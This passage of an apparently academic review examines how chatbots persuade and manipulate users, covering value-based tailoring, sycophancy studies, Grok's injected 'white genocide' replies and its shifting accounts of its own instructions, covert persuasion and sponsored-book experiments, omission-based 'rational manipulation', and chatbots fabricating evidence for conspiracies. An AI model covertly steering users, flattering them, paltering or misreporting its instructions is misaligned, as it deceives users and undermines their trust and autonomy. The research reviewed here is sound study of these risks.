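A more serious problem is that a fitted reply can leave out the weak points of a case. Anyone can criticise a public statement, including readers who know where the case is weak, but a chatbot that answers only one person's objections never has to mention a difficulty she hasn't noticed. This matters little when the subject is the moon landings. With a proposed tax, though, a thousand people could each get a sound answer to their own worry, and none of them would hear the objection that the persuader finds hardest to answer. Publishing the full case, including its weak points, alongside the chatbot would help.

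### Appealing to her own values

Whether an appeal to someone's values gives her a reason depends on what she is deciding. Respect for factory workers is irrelevant to whether Apollo 11 landed, but it may well be relevant to whether the government should pay for another landing, because that is partly a question about what matters. The same fact can also both appeal to her values and give her evidence. For example, the fact that 400,000 people worked on Apollo is some evidence against a hoax, because so many people would struggle to keep a secret, and she can assess that argument whatever she thinks of factory workers.

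The political philosopher John Rawls described a version of this called "reasoning from conjecture," in which one person argues from another's religious or moral outlook, without sharing it, to show that it supports a conclusion she has so far rejected. Micah Schwartzman's *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) defends the practice against three objections: that it is insincere, that it is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to say what someone else's outlook implies.

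Rawls's answer to the worry about insincerity was that speakers should explain what they are doing and say that they don't hold the premises themselves. A chatbot could easily meet that condition by telling a user that she mentioned caring about factory workers, and that it is offering an argument based on that concern, which she may or may not find relevant. The objection about authority is harder to meet, because a chatbot knows her values only from a few typed sentences, whereas a friend who argues from them has watched her live by them.

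The election-denial experiments in *Dialogues on Democracy* tested an appeal to values. Before the 2024 American election, the researchers recruited 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election and ran the experiments with them. Participants rated the likelihood that fraud had changed the 2020 outcome from 0 to 100. They also explained their view in writing and rated a one-sentence summary of it.

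In the first experiment, some participants had an information-tailored dialogue, in which the AI answered the claims they had made. Others had a values-tailored dialogue, for which the AI also received a summary of what they had written about their values. The comparison group's AI told them the fraud claim was false but had instructions not to argue with evidence or reasoning.

Belief that fraud had changed the outcome fell 3.7 points more after the information-tailored dialogue than after that bare contradiction, and 2.4 points more after the values-tailored dialogue. Confidence in the participant's own claim fell 4.1 and 2.2 points more, respectively, although the 2.2-point difference could be due to chance. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports no significant difference between the two kinds of tailoring, but this does not show that appealing to values works as well as giving information.

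The design doesn't support that conclusion. The AI in the values-tailored dialogue also had each participant's claim and reasons, so the experiment tested whether values add anything to an answer that already addresses someone's reasons. There is no sign that they do, and both estimates of their added effect are slightly negative. The margin of error is wide enough that, on the main question, the information-tailored version could have been nearly 4 points better, which is as large as its whole effect. The second experiment did not include the values-tailored dialogue, so it doesn't narrow that range.

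In the second experiment, the information-tailored dialogue lowered people's confidence in their own claim by 4.4 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs, while bare contradiction didn't lower it. On the broader question of whether fraud had decided the election, the difference between evidence and contradiction was small enough to be chance. Answering someone's reasons seems to affect mainly the claim she gave reasons for, which is roughly what one would hope.

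The values-tailored condition is hard to defend as respectful because the AI was instructed to work the participant's values into its arguments "organically" without making it obvious that it knew them. This is the opposite of what Rawls's condition requires. Participants had described their values in a survey and had no reason to expect that a persuader would read their answers. Some might not have minded, but they couldn't say so because the use of their answers was kept secret. Using their values apparently didn't make the AI more persuasive anyway.

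This study also compared showing the AI's side of the exchange in a chat window with showing it on ordinary survey pages. The format made no detectable difference to belief, but more people left the chat window (15% of those in the information-tailored condition) than the survey pages (6%).

### Using what a chatbot infers about her

The reply about the woman's family uses something true about her in a way she would resent. The reply is irrelevant to the landings and works only because she is lonely. Even *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favours fitting AI systems to individuals, acknowledges that a model with detailed knowledge of someone's biases and emotional vulnerabilities could choose the appeals most likely to overcome their resistance. It also describes a slower danger, "preference laundering," in which a system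 gradually shifts what users want towards what suits the system's owner, then appears to be serving their wishes.

Some tailoring is possible without a conversation. Political campaigns already fit one-way messages to people's interests and personalities, using profiles built from their data. But advertisers mostly can't hear a person's reasons, so they tailor mainly by inference. A chatbot can hear those reasons, but people also tell chatbots about their divorces and debts. Unlike a leaflet printed for everyone, conversation therefore makes the respectful kind of tailoring possible but also supplies better material for exploiting people.

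A chatbot can infer a person's state without exploiting it. If the woman's messages suggest that she is tired, for example, it might shorten its replies or suggest that she come back tomorrow. One way to tell whether a reply is exploitative is to imagine the chatbot stating why it chose that reply. The reply would still work if the chatbot said "I kept this short because you seem tired," but not if it said "I mentioned your family because you seem lonely." This rough version of the endorsement test also works for appeals to values.

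Jongepier and Wieland (2022), in *Microtargeting People as a Mere Means*, argue that companies and campaigns that use manipulative targeting act wrongly because they use people purely as instruments. Most critics point instead to the risk of bad consequences, and Jongepier and Wieland object that the verdict then depends on whether the harm is real. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online Manipulation*, treat personalisation as an "aggravating factor" that can make manipulation more effective, more harmful or harder to resist. The two views are fairly compatible. The loneliness reply would be manipulative even if the chatbot sent it to everybody, and sending it to the person it will hurt makes it worse.

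The difference between them matters because personalisation often has small measured effects. Akbulut and colleagues describe the findings as conflicting. In one set of experiments, AI-written messages fitted to people's psychological profiles persuaded significantly better than generic ones, but other work, including the political experiments with British adults, found little gain. Someone who objects only to the consequences would have to soften the objection as studies found little gain, but Jongepier and Wieland wouldn't, since a company that tries to exploit a person's weakness and fails has still treated her as a tool.

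Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied profiles and hidden aims together in conversations where people ask for advice. Their PUPPET study had 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain. Each chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and completed a questionnaire about their background, personality, moral values and goals. They then rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for instance that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. After 5 to 10 exchanges with GPT-4o, they rated the statement again. They also reported how confident they were, how personalised and persuasive the chatbot had seemed, and whether they thought it had manipulated them.

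The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six versions of the chatbot:

- Four had a hidden incentive and a choice of manipulative tactics, such as guilt, flattery or false scarcity. The incentive was either harmful, such as making a lonely user dependent on the chatbot, or prosocial, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. For each kind of incentive, one version used the participant's profile and one kept its advice generic.
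- Two had no hidden incentive and gave balanced advice, again with or without the profile.

The odds that a participant's belief moved in the harmful direction were about twice as high when the incentive was harmful. Some of that gap is to be expected, because the prosocial chatbots were pushing the other way. Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but this figure doesn't measure how far the chatbots persuaded people, because it counts movement in both directions and includes people who would have given a different number the second time anyway.

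Profiles seem to have mattered less. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation. Three of the four did little or no better when they also had the participant's personality scores, values and background. Predicting a change isn't the same as causing one, but if the profiles had been central to changing people's beliefs, they should have improved the predictions more.

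This comparison is imperfect, though, because even a chatbot told to stay generic reads what the user types and has to reply to it. When another language model rated how personalised the manipulative conversations were, on a scale of 1 to 5, those with profiles averaged 3.5 and those without averaged 2.8. Human raters saw a much larger gap, but they read only a handful of conversations and often disagreed. A questionnaire may add little to what a person reveals in ten messages about being lonely. If so, the small effect of profiles is no reason to worry less about what a chatbot can learn from the conversation itself.

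The prosocial versions had the same tactics as the harmful ones and the same instructions to steer people secretly. If a chatbot guilt-trips a lonely person into phoning a friend, she may be better off, but she would have grounds for complaint if she saw the instructions. The participants learned of the hidden incentive at the end, which users of a commercial service generally wouldn't.

### Agreeing with what she already thinks

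A chatbot can also fit its replies to the conclusion a person already holds, whatever her reasons. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes it as agreeing with users even when agreement isn't warranted. If the woman typed her suspicions about the stars into a sycophantic chatbot, it might congratulate her on noticing what others miss.

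Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with an AI over eight turns. They were randomly assigned either a model that tended to endorse what they had done or one that didn't. Those with the agreeable model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The agreeable model endorsed people about as often as leading commercial systems do.

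The effect also appeared without a conversation. In two other experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where outsiders had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a single reply. An agreeable reply raised their sense of being right by 62% and 43%, respectively. These figures aren't comparable with those from the live chat, because people may hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones. It made no significant difference whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral, or whether it was attributed to a person or an AI.

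People seem bad at noticing when a chatbot slants toward their own political views. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The one-sided selection of facts hardened people's views, while the flattery made the conversations enjoyable. Each fact might therefore pass as a reason the user could assess, but the selection would still mislead her, as the stream of crime reports does on Tarsney's news channel.

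Partisan newspapers also flatter their readers, but a newspaper has to take one side in public, where anyone can read it. A chatbot can tell a husband that he was right to walk out and, in a separate private conversation, tell his wife that she was right to lock the door. Each would probably think less of the advice on learning that the chatbot had agreed with both, so the influence fails the endorsement test even though the chatbot lied to neither of them.

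The best evidence against alarm is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to the decision. The AI was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82% expected the AI to push these people further apart.

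These findings conflict less than they appear to. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a franker one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable AI with no AI at all. An AI that flatters people but still mentions some facts on the other side can be better than no AI and worse than an honest one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a version instructed to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, though it didn't drive them apart. Participants also found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

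Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect some flattery from an AI and discount for it, much as they would with a salesperson. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, which fits this explanation and suggests that sycophancy has the most influence on people who haven't yet learned to expect it.

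## Aims the user cannot inspect

People can discount a salesperson's flattery because they know what a salesperson wants, but they may not know the aim behind a chatbot's flattery. If the museum's chatbot praises the woman's eye for photographs, the same words could be politeness, a habit of agreement left over from training, or a step in the museum's plan to change her mind about the moon landings.

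A user may be unable to see who pays for the chatbot, what instructions its system prompt contains, what kinds of reply its training favoured, or what it has left out. One-way messages can hide all of these too, but in different ways.

| What the user may not see | In a leaflet or advert | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | It usually names its publisher, though a sponsor can hide behind a front group | The operator's name may be visible while a sponsor's influence on a particular reply is not |
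| The instructions | The client's brief to the copywriter, which readers hardly ever see | The system prompt, which the operator can change overnight without altering the look of the chat window |
| What training favoured | The writer's opinions and habits, which show in the writer's other work | Tendencies that even the developer may be unable to list |
| What is missing | The same points for every reader, so a critic can name them publicly | Points that may differ from one conversation to the next |

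A secret brief matters less for a leaflet because the leaflet is finished before anyone reads it. The retired engineer can judge the museum's whole text without knowing what the museum asked the copywriter for. A system prompt, by contrast, keeps shaping later replies, including the answer to the woman's next question.

Sponsorship is also harder to separate from the rest of a conversation than from search results. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that people can scroll past sponsored search results or install an ad blocker, although many still fail to recognise adverts. In a chat, the model that answers the question may also be promoting a product.

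### What Grok's answers about itself were worth

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa with people who had asked about something else. Newsday (2025) reported that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck showed Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and received a reply about attacks on white farmers. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*, reported that when another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered and then added a paragraph about South Africa.

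The genocide claim is unfounded. Nolan and Smith cite South African police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and that most attackers intend to steal. Many of Grok's replies mentioned that courts had rejected the claim but still presented it as an open dispute in which "the truth is murky." A reader unfamiliar with the subject could have concluded that the evidence was evenly balanced.

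xAI eventually explained that an employee had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization, at 3:15 on a Wednesday morning, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Before that explanation appeared, people had tried asking Grok itself. When CNBC asked whether someone had programmed it to discuss the subject, Grok at first replied that the circumstances suggested a deliberate adjustment. By Thursday morning, it was replying that nobody had programmed it to do any such thing. Nolan and Smith received a third version, in which xAI had told Grok to accept the genocide claim as real and this had conflicted with its "core design." xAI's statement that evening confirmed that there had been an instruction, but not those details.

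The apparent confession in the first of these answers partly repeated what other people had already worked out, since Grok had referred to posts on X and news reports about its own behaviour. A chatbot produces answers about its instructions in the same way as its other answers. It may describe its instructions correctly, guess at them, or follow an instruction to deny them. A user who has only the reply can't tell which, so asking the chatbot about its aims doesn't give her an independent check on them.

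The words "impartial information" on a leaflet's cover are no better evidence of impartiality than a chatbot's claim to be impartial. But readers can easily see that the publisher wrote those words about itself. A chatbot's reply to a direct question sounds more like a witness's testimony, so people may give it more weight than it deserves.

People discovered the problem with Grok by comparing its replies, which were public, repetitive and far off topic. Golbeck thought someone had hard-coded the answer and a mistake had made it appear much more often than intended. If the same slant had appeared only in private conversations with people who asked about South Africa, it could have lasted much longer.

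xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts and promising to review changes to them. That lets outsiders inspect the instructions, but not what training favoured, and the instructions don't fully determine the replies. Two months later Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler," and xAI removed another directive. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), the data ethics lecturer Patrick Hall said that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Someone who had read the published prompt might not have foreseen what it would lead to.

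### Hidden influence and indifference

Two philosophical accounts disagree about whether an undisclosed aim is enough to make a chatbot manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting a weakness in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her.

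They emphasise secrecy because people are always under many influences and can usually notice and allow for them. People can't do this when an influence is hidden, which is why they feel "played" if they discover it afterwards. Lying is one way to hide an influence, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by inventing a visit from their mother. A guilt trip that the target doesn't recognise is another. If the target does recognise it, then on this account the other person has tried to manipulate them and failed.

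The definition doesn't make all manipulation wrong. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, because the arrangement is meant to work without their noticing. They allow that the benefit might justify it. Nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they give customers information to think about.

Klenk objects that the account leaves open whether the manipulator must hide the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way the message was produced. On the last reading, any unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative. Some manipulation is also visible. Buyers may know that an estate agent baked cookies before a viewing to make the house smell like a home, and still feel drawn to the house. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation must be hidden, then exposing it ends it, which encourages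 people to train victims to spot manipulation when they should be restraining the manipulators.

According to Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation*, manipulators are indifferent to whether their method shows the other person good reasons. On this account, if the method had not revealed any reasons to the listener, an honest persuader would have chosen a different one, whereas a manipulator would have kept any method that worked.

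One of Klenk's more surprising examples is a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment at all. The voters respond reasonably to sound arguments, yet Klenk considers them manipulated because the politician used the arguments only as an effective way to get elected. By contrast, a marketer who puts up a poster explaining the real benefits of a new medicine need not be manipulating anyone, even if the marketer doesn't care about the wider aims of the people who pass it. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that Klenk first called the manipulator's attitude "carelessness" but changed the word to "indifference" because manipulators often plan with great care.

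A system can be indifferent to its users' interests without anyone planning it. A website owner may let software pick whichever design sells most, without knowing that this design makes it hard to cancel. Similarly, if a chatbot's training favoured whatever replies kept people talking, its developers might not know how those replies did so.

The two accounts can lead to different verdicts on a truthful chatbot that the museum presents as neutral but secretly instructs to change visitors' minds. For Susser and colleagues, the verdict depends on whether the museum exploits a weakness, which it does if visitors check a seemingly neutral helper less carefully than an opponent. A clear notice of the chatbot's aim above the chat window would remove the problem.

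 A clear notice above the chat window would remove the problem.

Klenk's verdict depends on why the museum chose its explanations. If the museum would drop an explanation that convinced people without informing them, the chatbot isn't manipulative, even with the aim hidden. If it would use any explanation that worked, the chatbot is manipulative, even with the notice. Both accounts seem to identify something the woman could reasonably resent, either that the museum hid what it was doing or that it didn't care how it succeeded. The museum could fix either problem without fixing the other.

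Grok is a harder case for the hidden-influence account, because its replies were conspicuous and the employee's motive is unclear. Klenk's account fits more easily, because an instruction to give a set response whatever the question can hardly come from concern for the reasons of a user who asked about HBO.

Neither account shows that manipulated people lose their autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) reply to Susser and colleagues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that experiments are needed to determine whether online manipulation reduces autonomy.

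### Sponsored books

Salvi and colleagues ran two experiments in which 2,012 American ebook readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly picked one in five of the books at random to be "sponsored." Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked with one of five leading language models.

| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
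|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference as long as the chatbot described every book neutrally. The big increase came when the chatbot was told to persuade. No group read equally partial descriptions on an ordinary web page, though, so the experiments don't show how much of the increase depended on conversation.

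The chatbots rarely made things up. They wrote about 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, linked it more often to what the participant had asked for, and described the alternatives flatly or added caveats. Participants were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had played down the alternatives. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a participant who checked every sentence for lies would have missed most of the ways the chatbot favored sponsored books.

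Neither the participants behind the 40.7% figure nor those behind the 61.2% figure knew about the sponsorship. The chatbot behind the 40.7% figure also had instructions to hide its promotion, and it promoted less strongly as a result. It personalised less and treated the other books more fairly. The lower figure therefore came from weaker promotion, not from secrecy. Only 15% of that chatbot's users reported any bias, compared with 22% of those whose chatbot promoted books without trying to hide it.

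The share who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, but this difference could be chance. Judging by the margins of error, the true effect could be anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. The researchers tested the labelled version in a separate experiment in February 2026, a few weeks after the unlabelled one. In some conversations, the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of the book's quality.

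Salvi and colleagues then came close to testing whether people would endorse the influence once they understood it. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar, and between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book. They were then told which books were sponsored and allowed to choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop in the search group was an insignificant 1.2 points.

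Most people therefore kept their book, but that isn't quite the same as endorsing how they came to choose it. They could swap it for a dollar but not for one of the books the chatbot had undersold. The researchers had also asked them not to look the books up online, which real shoppers can do. People might also check more carefully when choosing a pension than when choosing a cheap ebook.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

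A shopper has at least raised the subject the sponsor cares about. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for its subject to come up. They built an AI assistant, which 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for everyday tasks. After about four weeks, the researchers added a passage headed "Private confidential goals" to the system prompt for 1,422 of the voters.

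The passage was an instruction for the model to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The model was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, when it fit naturally. The other participants used the assistant without this passage. At the end, 632 of them had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

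Eight weeks of covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a plausible range from zero to 0.069. The one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay every adult $1,500 a month, the covert effect corresponds to a shift of about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the overt effect to a shift of about 21 points.

Much of the difference arose because the covert argument rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to covert persuasion never encountered it. Exposure would have been even lower if the researchers hadn't added economic news and suggested topics to the assistant partway through. Even among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. They typically read about 54 words on basic income in a conversation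 that mentioned it, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

Timing may have mattered too. The researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the argument in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of encountering it was 0.14, though these people may have differed from other users. The overt conversation's effect may also have faded, but the researchers didn't follow up with anyone later.

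An earlier test on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions to present it favourably to some and to be balanced with others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The topics differ, so the comparison is rough, but a hidden slant apparently works much better once people are already discussing the subject, as visitors to the museum's chatbot would be.

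Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. Few people have firm views on basic income, and participants earned money for having at least ten conversations a week. Other features may have made it harder. Participants knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material. The researchers changed only the system prompt, whereas a company could also train a model to persuade.

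Users with the covert version were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would risk losing customers if it argued more forcefully. But people who sense a bias still don't know what the aim is, and asking might not help them. In the researchers' tests, the assistant's default model did not reveal its instructions when asked.

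### When disclosure changes little

The small effect is reassuring about elections, although Velez and colleagues note that it could still matter in a close one. It is much less reassuring about respect, because a failed attempt to manipulate people can still wrong them. If a company secretly instructed its assistant to work against customers' political views, even customers who never saw the argument could object to the company's intentions, though not to any effect on their beliefs.

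When persuasion still works after people learn the persuader's aim, this may be because the reasons were good or because the disclosure gave them little protection. The debunking chatbot also kept most of its effect when the researchers disclosed its aim. Good reasons are a plausible explanation in that case, since the evidence favours one side.

For the sponsored books, the second explanation is more likely. The researchers chose these books at random, so on average they suited readers no better than the others. If the chatbot had described every book fairly, about a fifth of people should have chosen a sponsored one, but with the labels, more than half did. Good reasons can't explain that gap, though the harm was probably slight because several of the books might have suited a given reader.

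Basic income falls somewhere in between. The overt chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, and it moved supporters and opponents in opposite directions. There are good reasons on both sides, so each group may have heard some. If people knew the chatbot was arguing a case, they would know it was leaving something out, but they wouldn't know what it had omitted.

This may be why the "Sponsored" labels had so little effect. They showed readers which book had a sponsor, but not that the chatbot was describing the other four less generously.

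### Exposing the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested a much more detailed kind of disclosure. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, adapted from the one in the PUPPET study. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

About half the participants saw an ordinary chat window. The others saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labeled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary showed a running count for the whole conversation.

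Participants with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, and those with the disclosures moved 3.3 points. The group with the disclosures also trusted the chatbot's intentions less and considered its advice more biased. Their intention to act on the advice fell too, though by less than their opinion of the chatbot's ethics did.

Even when people could see the tags, they challenged the chatbot about its motives in fewer than one in 20 messages. They argued with the content of its advice about six times as often, and about 40% of their messages showed no resistance. The disclosures may have worked mostly by changing how people read the replies rather than how they answered them.

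The experiment had no group that received only the initial warning, so it can't show whether the detailed explanations mattered. Every chatbot in it was manipulative, so it didn't test how the tags would affect someone talking with an honest chatbot, and an interface that made people distrust all advice would have looked just as successful.

The researchers had the chatbot plan its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed both. When they tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, two human readers agreed only moderately about which were present, and a language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance. An interface like this therefore needs access to the chatbot's plans, which normally only the operator has, and an operator with something to hide won't offer it unless a law requires it.

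Outsiders can also look for a hidden aim in a chatbot's replies, since it can affect users only through them. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and look for changes in its answers. People caught Grok in a similar way, though by accident. The museum could invite such checks by publishing its system prompt, naming whoever pays for the chatbot, and letting anyone question it as often as they like. The woman wouldn't have to do the checking herself, and she would have better grounds for trusting the chatbot than what it says about itself.

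## Whether questioning exposes a chatbot that misleads

A user who can't see a chatbot's instructions can at least question it. Plato complained that a text gives the same reply however often someone questions it. A reader therefore can't expose a deceptive leaflet by asking it questions. If questioning a chatbot did expose a false or one-sided case, dialogue would protect people in a way that print can't.

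How much questioning helps depends on how the chatbot misleads. Suppose a group of hoax believers runs the chatbot instead of the museum, and the woman is now undecided about the moon landings. The chatbot could mislead her in three ways:

- It could state something false, such as that nobody outside NASA picked up signals from the spacecraft.
- It could leave out evidence, such as the 382 kilograms of rock and soil that the astronauts brought back, which scientists in many countries have studied.
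- It could arrange true statements to suggest something false, which researchers call paltering. NASA probably recorded over its original tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. Together these facts sound like a cover-up, unless someone adds that copies of the broadcast survive and that five more landings followed the first.

The false statement is the easiest to deal with, because she can look it up and learn that a British observatory tracked the landing. If she looks up the tapes, she will find that the chatbot was right about them, though she may also come across the missing context. The rocks are the hardest case, since nothing in the conversation points to them. People seldom suspect such gaps. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave some of their 1,261 participants all the relevant information about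 an imaginary situation and others roughly half of it. Those given half tended to assume they had enough.

### What questions can draw out

Levine (2014) reports in *Active Deception Detection* that in most studies, people trying to spot lies from the way someone talks do only slightly better than chance, because no cue is reliable across people and situations. Levine recommends checking what the speaker says against outside information and prompting the speaker strategically. Levine, Blair and Clare found in *Diagnostic Utility* that well-chosen questions could raise accuracy above 70%, while others pushed it below chance.

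Getting a speaker to reveal something they would rather not mention also takes the right question. Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) studied job recruitment meetings in *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* and found that questions that presumed a problem drew out more bad news than general questions did. According to an article in Time, when the question was a general one about the company's culture, many people passed over complaints of abuse and talked excitedly about "Casual Jeans Fridays."

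The woman could easily get the same kind of answer. A chatbot can respond to "Is there anything to be said on the other side?" with a harmless concession. "What about the rocks?" is harder to dodge, but she can only ask it if she has heard of the rocks. Pointed questions may also work less well on a chatbot. Minson and colleagues found that they succeed because they make the asker seem assertive and knowledgeable, and that impression may affect software with fixed instructions less than it affects a person afraid of getting caught.

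Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. During the quiz, some chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model) or a human who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to push the right answer or the wrong one.

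When Claude pushed the right answer, people chose it 89% of the time. When it pushed the wrong one, they chose that 46% of the time, compared with 35% for the human persuaders. People therefore had some defence against deception, though part of it was presumably prior knowledge, and some who chose the wrong answer would have done so without any help. They also knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful," and they followed Claude less as the quiz went on. The researchers barred web searches, the best way to check a false statement.

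### Sound reasons with an awkward fact left out

A persuader can mislead by omission while believing every word. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls one form of this "rational manipulation" and gives five conditions for it:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim.
2. The persuader believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows a true fact that the other person might take as important evidence against the claim.
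4. The persuader deliberately leaves that fact out, for fear that it would mislead her.
5. She has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

The museum's chatbot could meet all five. Suppose the museum instructs it to argue that the landings happened and never to mention the erased tapes. The museum is sincere, and probably right that some visitors would read too much into the tapes. Everything the chatbot tells the woman is true. But if the chat window labels it a neutral guide, she has no reason to think that anyone is choosing which facts she hears.

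The fifth condition fails if the user knows to expect omissions from the chatbot. Breakey accepts that people expect them from lawyers, salespeople and others who are openly trying to win, and from speakers who announce that they will leave things out. People also wouldn't expect a scientist to bring up pseudoscience. A label such as "This chatbot argues one side" would therefore remove the charge of rational manipulation.

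The account needs some adjustment to apply to chatbots, because nobody may have decided to leave out any particular fact. An operator who has never heard of the tapes might only instruct the model to persuade, and the model might then leave them out because they don't help its case. Strictly, the operator didn't know the fact or suppress it, but this seems a weak excuse, since anyone who orders a one-sided case can foresee that it will omit things. A chatbot instructed to argue for something its operator thinks is false doesn't meet the second condition, but that hardly makes it better. Breakey says that influence outside the definition can still be wrong.

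Breakey thinks rational manipulation usually wrongs people in three ways. First, they haven't consented to it, and it fails a "sunlight test" because it works only if they don't understand what is happening. Second, it treats their reasoning as something to work around. Third, it takes over a judgement that was theirs to make, along with the decisions that depend on it. It also has a practical drawback, because if the woman later reads about the tapes on a hoax website, she has no answer ready and a new reason to distrust the museum.

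Breakey argues that a misled user's freedom to ask questions or look elsewhere doesn't excuse an omission, because she "doesn't know what [she] doesn't know," and because lying is wrong even though a diligent victim could find out the truth. But Breakey makes an exception for facts she already has, since she can bring those up herself. Questioning therefore protects her against omissions mainly when she already knows about the missing evidence.

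Breakey is more lenient towards written arguments, because an author with many readers can't address everything that might worry each of them, and a short text has room only for the main points. Lack of space can often excuse a leaflet that leaves out the tapes. It doesn't excuse a chatbot in a long discussion, which can continue for as long as the woman is willing. She may also have told the chatbot what she would consider relevant. The same omission is therefore harder to excuse in a dialogue than in a leaflet, even when the facts and the sponsor are identical.

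### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

The best evidence on how people fare against a misleading chatbot comes from the July 2026 version of *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Costello and colleagues report four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, they told the chatbot it could make up evidence.

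| Model | Average rise in belief after arguing for the theory (points) | Average fall after arguing against it (points) | Share of claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
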